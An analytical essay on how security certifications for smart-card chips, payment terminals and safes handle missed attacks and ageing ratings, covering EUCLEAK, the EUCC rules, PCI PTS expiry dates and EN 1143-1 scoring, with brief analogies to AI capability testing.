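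The 80 evaluations probably involved far fewer than 80 independent examinations, so the failure was less surprising than the figure makes it look. Roche's list contains 77 certification reports and 27 reports on later changes, and many of them concern the same products. One chip line received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. Certification rules allow evaluators to reuse earlier results, so a component that one laboratory has wrongly accepted can pass many later evaluations without anyone examining it again.

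Each explanation has a different remedy. Comparisons between laboratories can help correct wrong scores. If laboratories miss attacks, they need a wider search, for example by a second team that has not seen the first team's conclusions, or by outside researchers rewarded for what they find. Expiry dates and updated scoring tables help with outdated scores. They would have done little about EUCLEAK, because Infineon's chips were certified repeatedly and the flaw went undetected each time.

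The ROCA flaw of 2017 was also in an Infineon library, this time in the code that generated keys for RSA, another widely used cryptographic method. Roche names it among the most important recent vulnerabilities that independent researchers have found in highly evaluated products. The keys had a hidden structure that allowed an attacker to calculate the private key from the public one. A ROCA attacker can work on many keys remotely, without having to handle each device as EUCLEAK requires. ROCA also looks like a missed attack, because the structure was present in the keys from the start. But once researchers had published the method, the remaining effort was mostly computing, which becomes cheaper every year, so a flaw that begins as a missed attack can later show threshold drift.

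### What happened to the products and certificates

Roche notified Infineon, Yubico (maker of the YubiKey) and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024. Infineon told Roche in July that it had a working patch, which makes the mask as long as k. It offered Roche a patched chip to check, but Roche declined because the change would be hard to verify without the source code. When Roche published the attack in September, NinjaLab said that, to its knowledge, the patched library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

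Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) later issued new certificates for three Infineon trusted platform modules, chips that protect keys inside computers. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the modules met the security criteria only with updated software, and the BSI was still analysing other products based on Infineon's chips and libraries. The BSI said that manufacturers would tell their customers about any updates, and that some products might need risk management instead.

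The BSI also investigated German identity cards, passports and residence permits, some of which contain Infineon chips of the affected series. It concluded that the attack does not work on them, because the flaw affects only Infineon chips that run Infineon's own cryptographic library, a combination German documents do not use (heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*). The finding covers only German documents. Roche found several developers of passport software that use Infineon's library on Infineon chips, but did not test any passports.

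YubiKeys sold before May 2024 remain vulnerable. Yubico switched to its own library that month, but nobody can update the software on a key after it leaves the factory. The company rated the risk as low and said it would consider replacements case by case, though early customer reports suggested it was refusing requests from individuals. Roche sensibly advised people to keep using the keys, since they protect against fake login pages, a far more common threat than someone stealing a key and opening it. A product can therefore fail its certified level and still be the best option for its users.

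### How the European scheme deals with ageing

Zorz (2026) writes in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate shows buyers what a laboratory evaluated, in which version and configuration, but not whether the product is secure today. The EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, has several rules that apply after a certificate is issued. The European Commission set them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which has applied in full since February 2025.

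A certificate is valid for at most five years, unless a national authority approves a longer period. The holder can ask for a review when less than nine months remain, when the product changes, or when it wants to confirm that the product still resists current attacks. The certification body can also start a review if it has good reason.

If the product is the same but the threats have changed, the review is a reassessment. The laboratory that first evaluated the product examines it again, reuses the results that still apply, and concentrates on vulnerability testing. The European Commission set out the possible outcomes in December 2025. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or replaces it with one that lasts longer. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

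Having the same laboratory re-evaluate a chip saves time and works well when the score is outdated, because the evaluators already know the product and can check which attacks have become easier. It works poorly for finding a missed attack, because evaluators who overlooked a flaw the first time are likely to reuse the part of their analysis that contains the mistake.

Between reviews, the certificate holder has to track vulnerabilities in its product and in the components it depends on. National authorities also check at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen by risk. At that minimum rate, they would check about a fifth of certificates over a five-year validity period.

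When a certificate holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must analyse the effect on the certified product and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential. The result determines what happens to the certificate.

| Result of the analysis | What follows |
|---|---|
| The attack takes more effort than the certified level covers | The certificate stands, and the holder monitors the vulnerability |
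| The attack is within the certified level and a remedy exists | The holder proposes the remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate |
| The attack is within the certified level and no remedy exists | The certification body withdraws the certificate |

EUCLEAK shows how much can depend on the score. The attack is estimated at 18 to 30 points, and most of the affected chips claimed to resist attacks in that range. But the trusted platform modules were certified at the level below, which requires resistance of at least 25 points. Under these rules, their certificates could stand if the higher estimate is right, but they would need a remedy if the lower one is.

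The certificate holder makes the first calculation, although it has the most to lose from a low score. It has to send a report only if its analysis shows that the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate. The certification body can ask for all relevant information, but it first has to know or suspect that there is a problem. The regulation requires the analysis within a period appropriate to how serious and exploitable the vulnerability is, but sets no fixed deadline. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on Vulnerability Management and Disclosure and ECCG opinion* (2025) gives holders, laboratories and authorities more detailed guidance on these duties.

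A certification body can also suspend a certificate, normally for up to 42 days and for no more than a year in total. The certificate formally remains valid during this period, but the holder must tell its customers and stop advertising the product as certified.

Certification used to make patching difficult because a certificate applies to one exact version of a product. Under the EUCC, a developer can have its patching process certified together with the product. If a patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the certificate holder can then release it before the laboratory finishes evaluating it, as long as the holder sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days. This does not help devices that cannot receive updates, such as older YubiKeys.

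Withdrawing a certificate creates a different problem for products already in use. *Managing the risk for chip-based documents*, a response by the industry association Eurosmart to a 2021 draft of the scheme, points out that laws and contracts often require identity documents to have a valid certificate. If a certification body withdrew it, millions of documents could become unusable overnight, even if the attack posed little danger in practice. Devices for legally binding electronic signatures could lose their legal status in the same way.

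Eurosmart proposed that the law treat products already in use differently from products still to be sold. EU rules for tachograph cards, which record truck drivers' hours, already do this. A manufacturer may not start selling a card with a known vulnerability, but for cards in circulation the authorities can choose a suitable response, including withdrawing approval. Eurosmart also wanted laboratories to publish vulnerability findings separately from the decision on the certificate. The proposal serves the industry's interests, since manufacturers would face fewer sudden replacements. But separating the finding from the penalty also has an advantage, because evaluators may be reluctant to lower a score if doing so automatically forces a country to replace all its passports.

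### How quickly the rules change

The EUCC's scoring guidance is part of the law. An annex to the regulation lists each technical document with its version number, so the Commission must amend the regulation to make a new version binding. Eurosmart's *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*, a comment on an earlier draft amendment, called this process cumbersome and asked for a website that ENISA or the Commission could keep up to date. It also named four missing protection profiles, which are standard sets of security requirements for a type of product.

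The December 2025 amendment added two of the four profiles but kept the fixed lists. The European Commission had published its *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) for international comment on 4 August, and the final rules took effect on 29 December, almost five months later, not counting the time experts needed to write and endorse the documents.

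A five-month delay in updating the guidance is tolerable for hardware attacks. EUCLEAK took two years to develop, and laboratories can start testing for a new attack before the guidance covers it. The same delay would matter more if attack methods began to change within weeks.

### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

In September 2026, ENISA gained access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had caused concern, and began testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The EU had waited months for access (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). The test does not alter any existing rating, because under the EUCC only a certification body can change a certificate's status.

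AI could lower ratings, mainly by reducing the effort of identification, where an attacker has to understand unfamiliar code and invent a method. If a model had allowed a proficient attacker to develop EUCLEAK in under a week, then on the lower estimate the scoring table's identification points for time and expertise would each fall from five to two. The total would fall from 18 to 12, which is too low for any rating. The exploitation points would change less, since someone would still have to obtain the device, open it and place a probe over the chip. Ratings that depend mostly on the difficulty of inventing an attack are therefore the most exposed. Chips with a flaw like ROCA have even less protection, because the attacker needs no physical access.

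Evaluators would also have to decide how to classify an AI model used in an attack. They sort equipment by price and availability, and a model that only approved organisations can use is harder to obtain than one on general sale. If the developer later releases the model to everyone, the scores for many attacks could fall on the same day.

Laboratories could use the same systems to search for missed attacks. They have the source code, and checking a cryptographic library for variable-time operations is a well-defined task that a model could repeat for every certified product. Such a search might have found Infineon's inversion years earlier. It could also produce more findings than the scheme can handle, since each certificate holder has to analyse its own product and the certification body has to review each affected certificate separately.

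## Payment terminals: point scores with expiry dates

A payment terminal reads a customer's bank card and takes the PIN. It may stand on a shop counter for ten years, within reach of staff, customers and criminals posing as service engineers, and it has to be cheap enough for a small shop. The card industry sets a minimum for how hard a terminal must be to attack, measured at first in dollars and hours and now in points. It also handles threshold drift more bluntly than smart-card evaluators do, by setting a date when approval ends for a whole generation of terminals.

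### Visa's limit of $25,000 or ten hours

In 2004, Visa gave manufacturers four ways to qualify a terminal (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, *Thinking inside the box*, 2008). A terminal passed if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal. It also passed if inserting a bug to steal PINs would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or set off the terminal's detection.

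This is the simplest kind of effort limit, and it is easy to understand. But a terminal had to meet only one of the options, so it could pass by requiring enough of just one kind of effort. If fitting a $50 bug took eleven hours, the terminal would have passed under the ten-hour option, even though a thief who takes a terminal home for the weekend has eleven hours to spare.

Drimer and his co-authors at the University of Cambridge tested two of the most widely used terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece. Both models had passed Visa's evaluation. The Ingenico had also passed a second evaluation, which APACS, the British banks' trade association, arranged using the Common Criteria.

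The weak point was the data line between the terminal and the card. During a payment, the card sent the terminal its details, including a copy of its magnetic-stripe data, and the terminal sent the card the PIN to check. British banks had chosen cards that could not encrypt either message. A criminal who recorded both could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash in countries where cash machines did not yet read chips.

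The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. The researchers could reach the data line with a bent paperclip through small holes in the circuit board inside it, leaving no marks on the outside. On the Dione, they drilled a hole 0.8 mm wide in the back and pushed a 4 cm needle into a connector. With practice, attaching the tap took minutes. Recording and analysing the data needed a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience in digital design, according to the researchers' question-and-answer page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. At 2008 exchange rates, the equipment cost less than 2% of Visa's limit. The researchers repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

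### Why both evaluations missed the weakness

The attacks used paperclips and needles, which had not improved since the evaluations, so threshold drift cannot explain the failure. A survey carried out mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico engineers, had already described the same classes of weakness and suggested physical remedies.

The terminals did contain serious protections. Opening the Ingenico's case released a switch, a mesh of sensors guarded against drilling from behind, and resin covered the processor. These measures protected the secret keys of banks and merchants fairly well, but left customers' card details and PINs exposed. An industry insider told the researchers that each component met or exceeded good practice, but nobody had told the designers how their component fitted into the security of the whole system. The core specifications for chip cards and terminals ran to 726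 pages, with 2,126 more on testing and another 810 from Visa. Drimer and colleagues recommended adding a public document of a few pages that lists the threats and what each component must protect.

What an attacker gained from the tap also depended on which cards the banks issued. The banks chose cards that could not encrypt the PIN, which saved them perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. If the cards had been able to encrypt it, an attacker tapping the data line would have learned the card details but usually not the PIN. A laboratory that scores a terminal without knowing which cards customers will use can therefore badly misjudge the effort needed to steal a PIN.

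Visa and APACS may have set requirements that were impossible to meet. The researchers described, but did not build, a thin circuit board that a criminal could slide into the card slot to record the same data. They doubted that any small, cheap terminal could resist it. If they were right, a laboratory that applied the rules strictly would have had to fail every terminal on the market.

APACS kept its evaluation report secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory never considered a tap or considered it and overestimated how hard it would be. APACS said only that the evaluations had not identified specific vulnerabilities that needed further measures, which is consistent with either explanation.

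### How the industry replied

In November 2007, the researchers sent their findings to Visa, APACS, both manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for Common Criteria certification in Britain. Visa and Ingenico never answered their questions. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione brand, referred the researchers to the other organisations.

APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals or name the laboratory. It argued that the attack was harder than the researchers claimed, that it would be unprofitable, and that criminals had simpler methods. The claim that it would be unprofitable looks weak given the cases in Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009). A British court convicted one defendant of £2 million of fraud through tampered terminals, with the potential for another £16 million.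 In Ireland, criminals posing as engineers put Bluetooth bugs in supermarket terminals. Both cases show that tampering could be profitable, though neither shows that anyone used the paperclip method.

GCHQ replied that the Ingenico terminal was "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but not "certified". Certification requires a public report and a certification body that oversees the laboratory. APACS had approved the terminal itself, based on the secret report. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated", although few shopkeepers or cardholders would have known how it differed from "certified".

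### Who pays the laboratory

Drimer and colleagues blamed the failure partly on financial incentives. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, so they will prefer cheap, lenient ones, and laboratories competing for their business have a reason to be less strict. Official lists of approved laboratories are supposed to prevent this, but the researchers found no sign that any agency had ever revoked a licence, and suspected that agencies feared damaging confidence in the system. The people who lost most from a bad evaluation had no say in it. Banks approved the terminals, and they often accused defrauded customers of carelessness with their PINs.

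GCHQ answered that certification bodies take part in each evaluation and so counteract any decline in quality. This safeguard did not apply to the Ingenico terminal, because no certification body had been involved. Certification bodies did supervise the evaluations that missed EUCLEAK, so oversight can also fail.

Inexperience or an impossible requirement, rather than a laboratory's leniency to please a client, could have produced the result in the Cambridge study. But the incentive to please clients threatens any scheme based on effort scores, because the scores depend on judgement. An evaluator can add points that the client wants by rating an attacker as "expert" instead of "proficient", and few outsiders could say that the choice was wrong. An AI developer that tests its own model, or pays someone to do so, has a similar reason to overestimate the effort needed to draw out a dangerous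 ability, because a high estimate postpones expensive safeguards.

As a remedy, the researchers proposed rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities in certified products that the public has to rely on. They suggested $10,000 per vulnerability at one of the standard's middle assurance levels and $100,000 at the next level up. The certification bodies would pay, so that a careless laboratory would cost its own regulator money. More outside testing was needed, since manufacturers had offered over 200 types of terminal in Europe and the researchers' evaluation was the first open one of any of them. The rewards would work best for attacks that a laboratory had missed. In a dispute over how many points a known attack deserved, someone would still have to decide whether the finder had earned the reward.

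### Points for each part of the terminal

The PCI Security Standards Council, a payment industry body, adopted the terminal requirements in 2007. It explained in *POS PIN Entry Device Security Requirements* (2009) that it had converted the old dollar limits into points to match international standards more closely and make the calculations more general. Laboratories add up points much as they do for smart cards, but the council sets a separate minimum score for each thing an attacker might want, instead of one for the whole product.

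The table compares the 2009 minimums with those in the council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Security Requirements* (2010) and *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022). Where it gives two figures, the first is the minimum for identification and exploitation together, and the second is for exploitation alone.

| What the attacker wants to do | Version 2.1 (2009) | Version 3.0 (2010) | Version 6.1 (2022) |
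|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the keys that protect PINs | 35 | 35 / 15 | 35 / 15 |
| Bug the PIN keypad | 25 | 26 / 13 | 26 / 13 |
| Tamper with the chip reader | 16 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 |
| Change the messages on the display | 16 | 18 / 9 | 18 / 9 |
| Steal magnetic-stripe data | 14 | 16 / 8 | 16 / 8 |

The display is on the list because a false message could trick a customer into typing a PIN when the terminal is not encrypting input. The keys have the highest minimum, which makes sense if one key protects the PINs of many customers.

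Since 2010, an attack on a PIN keypad that scores I points for identification and X for exploitation has had to meet two conditions:

I + X ≥ 26 and X ≥ 13

Without the second condition, a keypad could pass because a bug was hard to design, even if any thief could then install it. Suppose engineers need months to design a bug, which earns 22 points, and a thief with their instructions can install it in 15 minutes, which earns four. The total of 26 would have been enough in 2009. Under the later rule the keypad fails, because its four points for installation are below the minimum of 13.

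The smart-card limit has no such condition. The condition is crucial for terminals because a gang designs a bug once and then fits it in as many shops as it can. Visa had already asked in one of its options what an attack would cost per terminal, which mainly concerns exploitation. The 2009 point system scored exploitation and the invention of the attack together, and the 2010 version separated them again.

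The minimum for the chip reader is harder to defend. Laboratories exclude the reader when they score the keypad, and the reader needs only 20 points, compared with 26 for the keypad. But version 6.1 lets a terminal send an unencrypted PIN to the card if the whole path lies within a protected environment. An attacker who wants the PIN from such a terminal can attack the reader instead of the keypad, so the keypad's higher minimum gives less protection than it appears to. The council does require 26 and 13 points for a newer type of secure reader, which works with phones and tablets that take the PIN in software.

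The council has also limited how many points a simple attack can earn. For attacks such as eavesdropping on a standard USB connection, *PTS POI Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 6* (2020) allows laboratories to count only time and expertise, and only for working out the general set-up and what to attack. A laboratory therefore cannot raise such an attack's score above the minimum by adding points for equipment or inside knowledge.

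### Have the minimums risen?

Four of the five minimums in the table rose in 2010, by one to four points. None has risen in later versions, up to at least 2022. The Green Sheet's *PCI SSC unveils new PTS requirements* (2010) reported that the 2010 version followed a three-year review, at a time when fraudsters were stealing terminals from shops. The 2009 and 2022 versions both state that the industry will periodically review the amounts as attack techniques evolve. Later reviews may have found the figures still adequate, but attackers' tools improved a good deal between 2010 and 2022.

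The payment council can raise its standard without changing the minimum scores. Like the smart-card experts, it can tighten its scoring rules, which it keeps in a separate document for laboratories.

The council has also changed the wording around the numbers. *Point of Interaction (POI) Modular Security Requirements* (2015) added that attacks on the keypad or chip reader "shall include a minimum of ten hours' attack time for exploitation". This appears to bring back Visa's old time limit, now in addition to the points instead of as an alternative. Version 6.1 no longer has that sentence in those requirements. It also separates two ways of extracting PIN keys that earlier versions covered with the same 35 points. Breaking into the terminal must still take 35 points, but attacks that measure its power use or other emissions now only have to be infeasible, which gives laboratories more room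 for judgement.

The consulting firm Grant Thornton compared versions 3 to 6 for Payments NZ, which sets the rules for terminals in New Zealand. *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* (2025) found that the physical requirements had stayed largely the same, while most changes concerned firmware (the terminal's built-in software) and the supply chain. The firm took the unchanged requirements as a sign that modern terminals resist tampering better than old ones, but the physical requirements would look the same if terminals had not improved.

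### Approvals that expire together

The council deals with obsolescence mainly by replacing the requirements every few years and letting old approvals expire. It published version 3 in April 2010, version 4 in June 2013, version 5 in September 2016, version 6 in June 2020 and version 7 in May 2025. The PCI Security Standards Council (2016) presented version 5 as protection against advances in attack techniques. For about a year after a new version appears, manufacturers can still get new terminals approved under the old one, which gives them time to change their designs.

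All approvals under one version of the requirements expire on the same day. A terminal approved under version 6 in June 2020 has almost twelve years before its approval expires in April 2032, while one approved in June 2026 has less than six. European smart-card certificates instead run for up to five years from the date of issue. A shared expiry date is easy for a shop to check. It also makes sense if the main concern is the age of the requirements, since laboratories tested both version 6 terminals against the same ones. But a terminal approved early can go more than a decade without anyone testing its hardware against newer attacks.

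Firmware approval expires sooner. Under version 6, it lasts three years, or until the terminal's own approval ends if that comes first. Version 5 had already required manufacturers to make firmware updatable. Grant Thornton considered regular firmware reassessment an important advantage of version 6. The shorter period for firmware is a reasonable compromise, because manufacturers can remotely update the software on terminals in shops but not upgrade the sensor mesh. The physical protections, which most of the point minimums concern, remain on the slower schedule.

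### When the dates moved

An expiry date limits threshold drift only if the organisation that set it enforces it. The council has postponed the dates for at least three versions.

| Version | Earlier expiry date | New expiry date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2020 | April 2021 | Supply problems during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| 5 | April 2026 | April 2027 | Difficulty replacing terminals |
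| 6 | April 2030 | April 2031 | Version 7 not yet published |
| 6 | April 2031 | April 2032 | Overlap with version 7 |

The security company VikingCloud reported the first of these postponements in *PTS POI v3 Device Expiration*. The council announced the version 5 postponement in *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025), seven months before the approvals were due to expire. It cited a shortage of technicians, limited supplies of hardware and complicated upgrades, especially for terminals built into unattended machines. The extension covers only models that already had approval.

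In the same announcement, the council conceded that older terminals may have "comparatively lower resistance to certain emerging attack vectors". It did not believe that one more year would materially increase the risk, but gave no figures. A laboratory could have produced some by using the scoring scheme to rate the easiest current attack on a few common version 5 terminals and reporting how far the totals had fallen since approval. Totals still above 26 would have given the council a good argument for the extension, and if they had fallen to 15, shops and banks would have known which terminals to replace first.

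Version 6 gained its two extra years for a different reason: the council wanted a year's overlap between versions, and version 7 was late. *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2024) kept version 6 open to new models for another year and extended all version 6 approvals by a year. A second bulletin with the same title (2025) did both again. It made sense to keep version 6 open, since manufacturers would otherwise have had no requirements to build to, but the council could have done that without extending approvals it had granted years earlier. Because it extended them, the delay in writing version 7 also prolonged the use of terminals already approved under version 6.

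How much an extra year matters depends on how quickly attacks become cheaper. If the cost of an attack halves every five years, it falls by about 13% during a one-year extension. If it halves every six months, as in the invented AI example earlier, it falls by 75%. The council may well be right that a year makes little difference to a terminal, but an AI developer could not safely assume the same about a capability test.

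Shops and AI developers also want more time for different reasons. Shops need technicians and new hardware to replace their terminals. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards without site visits, so it should find an expiry date easier to meet. It may still want to postpone the date if the safeguards would drive away customers, in which case it matters who can grant the extension.

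### Expired terminals still in shops

A terminal keeps working after its approval expires. According to the council's answer to *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?*, each payment brand decides whether shops may still buy or use expired models. Visa, for example, planned to stop new installations of version 3 terminals in April 2020 but delayed this by a year because of the pandemic. National bodies can be stricter. Payments NZ sets its own dates for withdrawing terminals and withdraws them sooner than many other markets do.

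The council also approves services that encrypt card data on its way from the shop to the payment processor. According to council guidance quoted by the payment company Bluefin, these services can keep their approval while using terminals that expired up to five years earlier. Under the current expiry dates, version 5 terminals could therefore remain in these services until April 2032, more than fifteen years after the council published the requirements they meet. The encryption reduces what a criminal can steal from the network, but someone who bugs the keypad gets the PIN before the terminal encrypts it.

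In *How PCI PTS v7 Will Impact Merchants and Payment Providers* (2026), Ingenico, one of the two manufacturers in the Cambridge study, advised shops not to regard an older version as a security weakness. This advice is more reassuring than the council's concession. An older terminal may still be safe enough for a small shop, but its version number alone isn't enough to show that.

### What version 7 changed

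Version 7 contains 59 changes to the requirements and 23 additions to the guidance, according to the council's announcement, *Just Published* (Malone, 2025). It has new rules for fingerprint readers and other biometric equipment, and allows an optional, more accessible way to enter PINs. Terminals may also run third-party applications, which Ingenico says must stay in an isolated environment without access to card data.

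The most important keys inside the terminal, such as those that verify its firmware, now need a strength of at least 128 bits, up from 112. Since each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, trying them all takes 65,536 times as much work as before. Neither Malone nor Ingenico lists a higher point minimum for physical attacks among the main changes.

Terminals normally have to erase their secret keys as soon as they detect tampering. Version 7 relaxes this older principle by letting some keys remain if an attacker would have to destroy the processor to extract them and if knowing them would not reveal earlier transactions. The exception therefore depends on what an attacker could gain as well as on how hard the attack is.

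Ingenico reports that the council is also considering smaller updates in response to new developments, possibly instead of a complete new version of the standard in 2028. Laboratories could then test new terminals against recent attacks sooner. But the expiry dates depend on the numbered versions, and the approvals for version 6 lasted longer because version 7 came late. If the council publishes only small updates, it will need another way to decide when old terminals must be retired.

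## Safes and barriers: minutes of attack with listed tools

Industry bodies have standardised burglary tests for nearly a century. Testers usually attack a sample safe, vault door or fence and record how long it resists. The result depends heavily on their tools, since a door that resists a screwdriver for an hour may give way to an angle grinder in a minute. The result also goes out of date as better tools go on sale, so these tests are a useful example of how a rating can cope with threshold drift.

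### Minutes, toolkits and weighted scores

*Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020) compares more than 50 standards from around the world. The review comes from the European Security Systems Association (ESSA), an industry body, and its author works on standards committees.

The simplest rating is a number of minutes. The American vault standard UL 608 has four classes, from 15 minutes to two hours, and testers use the same tools for all of them. A buyer can compare the minutes with the time guards need to respond to an alarm. But the number doesn't show which tools the testers used. Two levels of the American standard for cash machines are both rated at 15 minutes, yet ESSA considers one at least four times as secure as the other because the tool lists differ. A minute with a screwdriver also counts the same as a minute with a heavy tool that might set off an alarm, and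 the rating excludes the discs or drill bits that the attack wears out.

Other standards specify a toolkit, the fixed list of tools that testers may use at a given rating. In the European test for doors and windows, EN 1630, testers can cut with a knife in the lowest class, an axe in the fourth and a disc grinder in the fifth. Buyers can see which tools a product resists, but a manufacturer can't calculate whether a thicker door would reach the next class, because that class involves different tools. Each step up therefore usually needs a new test. The rating also doesn't reflect how much of the toolkit an attack requires. The third class allows about 30 tools, and a door that comes off with one Allen key scores no worse than a door that takes just as long to open with a hammer, wedges, a crowbar, a hacksaw and a drill.

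A weighted score counts the minutes but gives more weight to tools that are noisy or hard to bring. ESSA considers this approach the closest to a real burglary, and most countries that wrote completely new standards in the past 40 years chose it. But a committee has to agree on a subjective weight for every tool, so revisions involve compromises and often take longer than revisions of other standards. ESSA advises committees to recheck the weights every few years because the risks change.

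Machines would give more consistent results than people. For security glass, a machine swings an axe, and the glass's class depends on the number of blows. Machine testing has not become the main test for complete products because machines, unlike skilled burglars, don't adjust to what they find while drilling. AI testers face a similar choice between automated benchmarks, which are easy to repeat, and skilled people who adapt to the model.

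### How European safes earn their grade

The European standard for safes and strongrooms, EN 1143-1, scores them in resistance units, which combine attack time with weights for the tools. One unit is the resistance that a safe offers to one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition of EN 1143-1 with its full scoring rules.

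A tool's coefficient reflects how likely the tool is to give the burglar away through noise, smoke or fumes. It is set at 5, 7.5, 10, 15 or 35 units per minute. The tool's basic value is a one-off number of units for the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and operating it, including the knowledge this takes. The basic value is 0 for a screwdriver and 300 for the largest concrete drill for attacks on strongrooms.

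For an attack with several tools, the score is

V = c × (t₁ + t₂ + …) + (B₁ + B₂ + …)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the minutes each tool is in use, B₁, B₂ and so on are the basic values, and c is the highest coefficient among all the tools. Testers round the result up to a whole number. The 2019 edition lists no change to this formula.

The highest coefficient applies to every minute of the attack, including the minutes with quieter tools. Ten minutes with a tool rated 5 and one minute with a tool rated 15 score 11 × 15 = 165 units before basic values are added. Scoring each tool separately would give 65. The rule is partly reasonable, because one noisy minute can bring the police while the burglar is still working. But if the burglar saves the noisy tool for the last minute, the attack is quiet until then and the formula overstates its difficulty.

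The test team studies the drawings and chooses the tools and methods it expects to give the lowest score. Two people can work on the safe at once, but they may not pick the lock. The team makes at least one attempt at partial access, meaning a hole about 12 cm wide, and one at complete access, meaning an open door or a hole about 35 cm wide. A safe has to reach the minimum score for both.

| Grade | Units for partial access | Units for complete access |
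|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| VI | 270 | 400 |

The scale for safes continues up to grade X, which requires 900 and 1,350 units.

Suppose testers gain complete access to a safe by using an electric building hammer for nine minutes and a long crowbar for two. The hammer has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. The crowbar has a lower coefficient and a basic value of 7. Leaving aside a few units for chisels, the score is 10 × 11 + 25 + 7 = 142, which is enough for grade III if partial access is hard enough too. The table shows how hypothetical changes to the hammer would affect the safe's score.

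| Change | Minutes | Coefficient | Basic values | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 32 | 142 | III |
| Hammer is easier to get and carry | 11 | 10 | 18 | 128 | III |
| Hammer is quieter | 11 | 7.5 | 32 | 115 | II |
| Hammer is faster | 8 | 10 | 32 | 112 | II |
| Hammer is quieter and faster | 8 | 7.5 | 32 | 92 | II |

If hammers became quieter and the committee lowered the coefficient from 10 to 7.5, the same safe would lose a grade. A faster hammer would have the same effect once testers were allowed to use it, without any decision by the committee. Making the hammer easier to obtain would matter less. Smart-card evaluators score the price and availability of equipment in bands, but here these affect only the basic value, and 32 units are about 2% of what a grade X safe needs.

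### Why laboratories break in faster than burglars

A laboratory usually opens a product several times faster than a burglar would, according to ESSA. Laboratory staff carry out such attacks regularly, can study the manufacturer's drawings, and get several attempts. A burglar may never have seen the model and has to succeed on the first attempt.

The way testers keep time widens the gap. Under EN 1143-1, the clock generally runs only while a tool is touching the safe. Testers fit discs and drill bits beforehand, and they stop the clock to inspect damage, clear debris or move a drill stand. The basic value allows for the initial set-up, but a burglar has to spend time on all of these tasks. BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), the British publication of the standard's current edition, warns that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than tests, depending on the criminal, the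 site and the tools available.

This error benefits a safe's owner, because the safe will probably last longer than it did in the test. Redwood Research proposes an AI test team with more skill than the attackers it represents, which would also err on the side of caution by finding a dangerous ability before most attackers could. The evaluations of Infineon chips and British payment terminals instead overstated security, missing or underrating attacks that outsiders found.

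Because a laboratory's testers are faster than burglars, a safe's certificate can also hold up when tools improve, but only up to a point. Suppose testers open a safe in 10 minutes and a burglar with the same tools would need 30. If a new tool halves the burglar's time to 15 minutes, the safe still lasts longer than it did in the test. If the tool cuts the time to a quarter, the burglar gets in after 7.5 minutes, which is less than the test time.

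### A second list of tools for safes

The committee responsible for EN 1143-1 updated the standard in 2019 because burglars could easily buy more effective tools than those on the original list. *T2 certification*, an article by Brookes for the safe maker Chubbsafes, describes the main changes. Disc cutters went from 800 to 1,350 watts and got thinner, more abrasive discs. The new list also includes circular saws and hole cutters with hard tips, more kinds of thermal lance (an oxygen-fed pipe that burns through metal), and stronger building hammers.

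During the review, laboratories tried the new tools on existing safes. They kept the individual results confidential, but Brookes reports that some high-grade models would have dropped by as much as two grades, for example from V to III. By the minimums above, such a safe must have lost more than a third of its score. The drop also matters financially, because British insurance guidance reproduced by Standards Malaysia recommends keeping almost three times as much value in a grade V safe as in a grade III one.

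The committee nevertheless left the original list almost unchanged and made testing with the new tools optional. A safe that passes with them gets T2 after its grade. The standard already had similar optional marks for resistance to explosives, gas and core drills. Chubbsafes' *T2 Certification* says the standards groups saw no evidence that certified safes had significant weaknesses in real burglaries. Chubbsafes sells both kinds of safe, so it has reasons both to reassure existing customers and to promote the new mark. The explanation is still plausible, because if laboratories are several times faster than burglars, a safe could lose a third of its score and remain stronger in practice than its grade implies. But evidence of weakness would emerge only if somebody recorded the safe's grade and the burglar's tools after each break-in.

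Keeping the old list makes a grade V safe from 2012 easy to compare with one from 2022, because both have met much the same requirements. But buyers have to know what a missing T2 means, and a manufacturer whose safe would lose two grades has little reason to apply for the mark.

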